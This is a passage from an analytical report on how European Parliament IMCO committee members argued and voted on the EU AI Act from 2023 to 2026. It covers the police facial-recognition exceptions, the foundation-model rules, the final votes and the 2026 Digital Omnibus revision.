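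Some of the EPP's negotiating partners were angry about this. Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA) asked Schwab whether he thought it acceptable to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. He added that Russia had also relied on criminal law when it used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons. Schwab replied that the EPP had asked for a separate vote from the start and that many MEPs outside his group wanted the exceptions. He said there were only two, for missing children and terrorism. His colleague Geoffroy Didier, an IMCO substitute, listed a third that would have covered many more cases: arresting people suspected of offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

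Didier accused the left of putting ideology before security. Krzysztof Hetman, one of IMCO's vice-chairs, supported using AI to prevent attacks and find abducted children, but only in strictly defined cases and if an independent court had ordered it. Tom Vandenkendelaere, who had missed the committee vote, wrote that he could not support a complete ban. He wanted judges to approve each use in advance and to limit it in time and place.

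On the other side, Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) asked MEPs to imagine the worst politician in their country with a remote control for such a system. Karen Melchior (Renew) argued that the police already had effective tools that did not infringe fundamental rights. She also called for bans on "pseudo-scientific" behavioural recognition and on automated decisions about migrants.

The disagreement was partly about speed. Jeroen Lenaers, an EPP member of LIBE, said that 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours, which leaves little time to search recorded footage. Opponents such as Kolaja objected that cameras able to find one child could also identify everyone else, and that a later government might use them differently. Benifei, the IMCO rapporteur, defended the committees' text as a middle way because it let the police search recordings with a judge's permission once someone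 had committed a crime. Requiring permission limits how the police use an existing system, but it does not answer the objection to building one.

Parliament voted on 14 June. HowTheyVote.eu lists 28 separate votes before the final one, ten of them on the bans in Article 5, including one on the committees' changes to the paragraph on real-time identification. The list gives amendment numbers without totals or names, so the speeches are better evidence of how IMCO's members divided. Among members with no formal role on the file, those who asked for exceptions came from the EPP and Renew, while those who defended the ban came from the Greens/EFA and Renew. The ECR members who spoke did not mention facial recognition.

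Members' views of the ban were also a poor guide to their votes on the whole text. Hetman and Didier had voted in favour in May, although they wanted the same kind of exceptions as Schwab and Ansip.

All the EPP's amendments on the subject failed, Agence Europe reported. According to Table.Media, the plenary changed nothing in the committees' text, so Konečná's condition for supporting it was not met. Parliament then adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. About 80% of those voting were in favour, almost the same share as in the committees. Benifei said a very large majority of the EPP had supported the text despite losing on facial recognition. The trilogues started that evening.

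### ChatGPT and general-purpose AI

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the deadline for amendments. The Commission's proposal had no rules written for systems of this kind. During the negotiations, the committees added rules for foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to label the output as AI-made, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Developers who broke these rules could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

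Vandenkendelaere defended this approach more fully than any other IMCO member without a formal role. He wanted Parliament to put systems like ChatGPT in an intermediate category with extra transparency duties rather than classify them all as high-risk. He wanted stronger safeguards for uses that could harm people's health or fundamental rights. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur, took largely the same position and spoke of quality standards instead of bans. Kim Van Sparrentak, her counterpart in the Greens/EFA, put more emphasis on binding limits. She wanted mandatory environmental standards for large models and did not trust their developers to regulate themselves.

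Alexandra Geese (Greens/EFA) worried about the models' effect on democracy. She expected people to use them to mass-produce disinformation and deepfakes, which social media algorithms would then spread faster than good journalism. She thought the rules for individual high-risk uses would not be enough and that the law also needed procedures to make the models themselves safe. Labelling would help with honest users, but it might not stop someone who wanted to deceive.

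Melchior was more concerned with AI developers. She was pleased that the text gave open-source developers, who publish their software for others to use and change, room to experiment without "being buried in paperwork".

### Consumers, workers and students

IMCO is responsible for consumer protection, but its members said surprisingly little about particular harms to consumers. The main exception was Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (S&D), who mentioned an insurer that turned someone away because of their neighbourhood and a smart toy that endangered a child. She also saw benefits in AI, and began with projects under way in Portugal, including systems to detect online gambling addiction and predict how many patients would arrive at hospital emergency departments.

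Other members discussed consumers in more general terms. Hetman thought clear rules would give them confidence in the technology, while Kosma Złotowski (ECR) wanted to balance consumer protection against the paperwork for small companies. Carlo Fidanza (ECR) listed consumer protection, privacy and intellectual property among the values that AI must not undermine. Melchior welcomed the practical rights to have an AI system's decision explained and to challenge it.

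The more specific warnings concerned people at work or in education. Konečná talked about monitoring and dismissal. Kolaja spoke about software that monitors students during exams, which the text classed as high-risk, because a malfunction could ruin a student's career.

### Larger and longer-term risks

By June 2023 several well-known researchers and executives had warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Geese was the only IMCO member without a formal role on the file to bring up extinction in the debate. By her account, half of AI researchers in a 2022 survey, which she did not name, saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. She asked how many MEPs would board a plane with that chance of crashing and compared the AI Act to aviation safety rules, then quickly moved on to disinformation. The aviation comparison overstated the reach of the law, which had been designed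 mainly around particular uses of AI, although the new duties for foundation models went somewhat further.

Benifei had opened the debate with almost the opposite emphasis. He said that Europe was responding to existing risks, and noted that warnings about extinction often came from the big technology companies themselves. Some MEPs outside IMCO's March roster took the warnings more seriously. Elżbieta Kruk (ECR), for instance, cited an open letter by AI researchers and industry leaders and said that humanity could not risk losing control of its civilisation.

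Most IMCO members who discussed the longer term were worried about Europe's economy. Beata Mazurek (ECR) feared that badly designed rules would make Europe fall behind in innovation, and saw AI as a chance for Polish companies to establish themselves in a young industry. Botoş said that Europe was already behind and should avoid needless restrictions, though he had voted for the text in May. He also wanted schools to prepare people for AI. Adam Bielan (ECR) was happier with the compromise, especially its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under the authorities' supervision. He and Mazurek had both missed the committee vote, but his speech makes it unlikely that he had stayed away in protest.

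Fidanza worried that AI could have dehumanising effects and said it had to remain at the service of people. He also acknowledged the criticism that the EU had gone too far too early, replying "perhaps so". He wanted the law to leave room for governing later advances, so that Europe would not be chasing rivals that had moved faster. Leitão-Marques, from the other side of the chamber, also hoped the law would be flexible enough to stay relevant for a long time.

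## The final votes of 2024 and the members' later positions

The December 2023 deal gave the EPP most of what it had failed to win in the plenary that June. The final Act still bans the police from identifying people in public places in real time, but it largely restores the Commission's exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing attacks and catching suspects in serious crimes. For suspects, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, compared with the three Geoffroy Didier had mentioned in the debate. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, as in the Commission's proposal.

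The negotiators also narrowed Parliament's ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and schools, dropping policing and border control. Under the agreed text, a system on the high-risk list could avoid the high-risk rules if it posed no significant risk, for example because it only did a narrow procedural task, but systems that profiled people always had to follow them. The negotiators turned Parliament's duties for foundation models into rules for general-purpose AI, which require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report incidents, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

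### The committee vote of 13 February 2024

IMCO and LIBE approved the deal by 71 votes to eight, with seven abstentions. IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, spoke of an "overwhelming majority" and hailed the first AI act in the world, according to Clark's *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote* (2024). The 83% share in favour was almost the same as in May 2023, although 16 fewer members voted.

Reports of the vote give only totals, so they do not show which IMCO members opposed the deal or whether any had changed sides since May. One critic, the Greens/EFA member Patrick Breyer, who sat on LIBE, said the safeguards did not go far enough, according to InformationWeek's *EU AI Act Takes Another Step Forward*.

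### The plenary vote of 13 March 2024

Many MEPs praised the text in the debate the day before the vote, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Parliament then adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists another 87 MEPs as not voting.

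The European Parliament's official list records each member's vote. The table compares these votes with the committee vote of May 2023 for the 56 people on IMCO's March 2023 roster, including the substitutes and the six probable full members. The 24 people not in the table voted in favour both times.

| May 2023 (committee) | March 2024 (plenary) | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Against | For | Kokalari (EPP) |
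| Abstained | For | Schwab (EPP); Ansip, Charanzová, Løkkegaard (Renew); Basso, Tovaglieri (ID) |
| For | Against | Kolaja (Greens/EFA) |
| For | Abstained | Hahn (Renew) |
| Against | Against | Jurzyca (ECR); Konečná, Pelletier (The Left) |
| Did not vote | Abstained | Grapini (S&D); Buchheit (ID); Radačovský (non-attached) |
| Did not vote | For | Arias Echeverría, Comi, De Meo, Kovatchev, Tomc, Vandenkendelaere (EPP); Aguilera, Angel (S&D); Ijabs (Renew); Bielan, Mazurek (ECR); Campomenosi (ID) |
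| For | Did not vote | Hetman, Manders (EPP) |
| Did not vote | Did not vote | Maldonado López (S&D); Gallée (Greens/EFA); Fidanza (ECR) |

Eight of the 18 people who did not vote in May 2023 were substitutes and may have had no right to vote that day. The five who did not vote in March 2024 are also missing from the next roll call that day, so they had probably missed the session or left Parliament rather than avoided this law in particular. Stelios Kouloglou (The Left), who had joined IMCO after the roster date, however, took part in the votes immediately before and after the AI Act but not in the vote on the Act itself.

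MEPs can also have a correction printed under a roll call, though it does not change the result. Nobody on the IMCO roster did so for the AI Act.

In the final vote in March 2024, 43 of the 51 roster members who voted were in favour. This was 84%, about the same share as in Parliament as a whole (85%). IMCO had been more sceptical than the other committee in May 2023, when 74% of its voters supported the text, compared with 86% of the other voters in the joint session.

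### Why seven members came round

The exceptions for the police probably explain several of the seven changes from opposition or abstention to support. This is an inference from what the members had asked for in 2023, since they did not explain their votes in March as fully as some of them had in June.

The final Act allows almost exactly what Andrus Ansip had asked for, and it contains both of the exceptions Andreas Schwab had defended. Tom Vandenkendelaere, who had missed the committee vote but shared their view, also voted for the Act in March.

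This explanation fits Dita Charanzová less well, because her complaint had been broader and the exceptions addressed only part of it. Morten Løkkegaard's reasons remain unclear.

The decision by Alessandra Basso and Isabella Tovaglieri was probably collective. Sixteen of the 18 Italian members of ID who voted in March supported the Act, including Annalisa Tardino, who had abstained with Basso and Tovaglieri in committee.

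The choice members faced had also changed. In May 2023 they could abstain to send a message to negotiators, who still had months of bargaining ahead. By March 2024 the deal was finished and the European elections were three months away, so rejecting the text would have left the EU without an AI law for a long time. Members who disliked parts of the Act but wanted common rules across the EU therefore had a good reason to vote for it.

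Arba Kokalari's change is the most striking, because the final Act kept so much of what she had tried to remove in 2022. It still included a public database of high-risk systems and required providers to keep documents for ten years. The maximum fine for most breaches was 3% of worldwide turnover, three times what she had wanted. But the final text did allow the police uses of facial recognition she had asked for in June 2023.

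Her Swedish EPP colleague Tomas Tobé, who had voted against the text with her in committee, also switched to supporting it. Jörgen Warborn, another Swedish EPP member, whose amendments had partly matched hers, abstained.

### Why Hahn and Kolaja moved the other way

Svenja Hahn's abstention was unusual because she had negotiated the Act for Renew in IMCO. In Renew Europe's press release on the day of the vote, she listed as successes the classification of risks, the regulatory sandboxes and a definition of AI in line with the OECD's, which had been one of her aims in 2022. She also said that she had wanted "an even more innovation-friendly regulation", but thought it important that developers now had a legal framework.

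Hahn made this criticism in a statement that does not mention her abstention. Her party's position probably mattered too. Moritz Körner and Jan-Christoph Oetjen, from the same German liberal party, had also voted in favour in May 2023 and abstained in March 2024. The party's other two MEPs abstained as well. The exceptions for the police may have been another reason for her abstention, since she had proposed a ban without exceptions in 2022.

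Marcel Kolaja's vote against the final Act is more consistent with his earlier speeches, since the Act let governments build the kind of facial recognition system he had warned about. Breyer, also a Pirate MEP, had also supported the text in committee before opposing it in March. The other two Pirate MEPs voted against it too, which suggests that the four had agreed on a position. Breyer's complaint about weak safeguards is evidence of what that position was, but it doesn't establish Kolaja's own reasons.

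Kolaja was the only IMCO defender of the ban to vote against the deal. Karen Melchior voted in favour, as did the other four Greens on the roster who took part. In the Greens/EFA's *Debriefing of the March 2024 plenary session* (2024), Kim Van Sparrentak, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, called the adoption "a historic milestone" and praised the "solid rules for ethical AI". Alexandra Geese had asked for procedures to make the models themselves safe, and the final Act contained some, at least for the most powerful models. The Greens therefore made real gains, although they lost on facial recognition.

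### The other dissenters

Eugen Jurzyca was in a minority in the ECR, which split 38 to eight, with 13 abstentions. Adam Bielan and Beata Mazurek voted in favour, which is further evidence that they had not missed the committee vote in protest. Kateřina Konečná and Anne-Sophie Pelletier were among the 21 of The Left's 29 voters who opposed the Act. Konečná had wanted hiring and school admissions software always to count as high-risk. The final text partly met this demand. Software that profiles applicants cannot use the exemption for low-risk systems, but a simpler tool for sorting applications might qualify for it.

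Maria Grapini was the only S&D member to abstain. Her reasons are not known, and neither are Miroslav Radačovský's. Markus Buchheit abstained with the rest of his party, the Alternative for Germany (AfD). His colleague Christine Anderson (2024) explained the party's decision in an article titled *AI*. She wrote that AI offered great opportunities but could also lead to "social and digital hell", and warned that governments might misuse it, as well as criminals and companies. Buchheit may have had reasons of his own.

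### Members who stayed in AI policy

Several of these MEPs returned to Parliament after the June 2024 elections. IMCO re-elected Cavazzini as its chair by acclamation for another two and a half years, her third term according to Agence Europe's *Germany’s Anna Cavazzini re-elected as chair of European Parliament’s Committee*.

The ECR's representation on IMCO changed almost completely. An ECR Group membership list dated March 2026 has six full members and six substitutes. Only Kosma Złotowski, again a substitute, was also on the 2023 roster. Bielan had become the group's coordinator on foreign affairs and Carlo Fidanza its coordinator on agriculture.

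Kokalari gained the most influence over the Act, less than three years after voting against it in committee. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws that included amendments to the AI Act. IMCO and LIBE again shared the file. Kokalari became IMCO's rapporteur and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, became LIBE's, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported. Kokalari promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". The European Parliament's *Arba Kokalari*, her page on its website, lists the committees' report of 19 March 2026 among those she wrote as rapporteur.

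### The revision of 2026

Parliament dealt with the revision much faster than with the original law. IMCO and LIBE approved their report on 18 March by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The plenary adopted a negotiating mandate on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The two committees endorsed the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to four, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported.

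The main change was to delay the high-risk rules. Those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, had been due to apply from August 2026. Parliament's mandate moved that date to December 2027 and set August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* (2026). The aim was to give companies and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that explain how to comply.

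The revision also reduced overlaps between the AI Act and other product laws. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission can limit the Act's application to medical devices, toys, lifts and boats where the sector's own law has similar AI requirements. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, but the Commission can add safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. Schwab had said in 2023 that Parliament's text spared makers of medical technology such duplication. The need for a new mechanism suggests that the final Act had not fully solved the problem.

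These changes resemble some of Kokalari's amendments from 2022, but the revision also tightened the law in some ways. Starting in December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. It gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, so companies may have to wait longer for one of the features that Hahn and Bielan had valued most.

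Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). Parliament said more cautiously in its press release that the changes kept the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The pause applied mainly to the high-risk rules, which contain most of the duties that Kokalari and Jurzyca had objected to, while the existing bans remained in force.

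### Votes on the revision

Parliament adopted the revision on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The mandate in March had received 569 votes in favour, according to iubenda. Judging by the totals in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, most of the abstentions came from the right, with 135 from the ECR and two groups formed after the 2024 elections, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations.

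These groups thought that the revision did too little to simplify the Act. The Patriots had tried to have the deal rejected, but lost by 468 votes to 135. The Greens/EFA and The Left, however, saw no need to reopen the Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but welcomed the ban on tools that create fake nude images, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Left mostly voted against the revision, while the Greens voted for it by 35 to 2, with 9 abstentions.

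Alex Agius Saliba (S&D) voted in favour. For most other former IMCO members, the group totals offer only clues:

- Schwab and Kokalari almost certainly supported the revision if they voted, since the EPP cast 167 votes in favour and none against, with one abstention.
- Christel Schaldemose probably did too. The S&D voted 114 to four in favour, with 11 abstentions.
- Cavazzini and Van Sparrentak are less certain, because about a quarter of the Greens who voted did not support the text.
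- Virginie Joron, now in Patriots for Europe, probably abstained. So did 51 of the 77 voters in her group and 57 of the 73 French MEPs who voted.

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.
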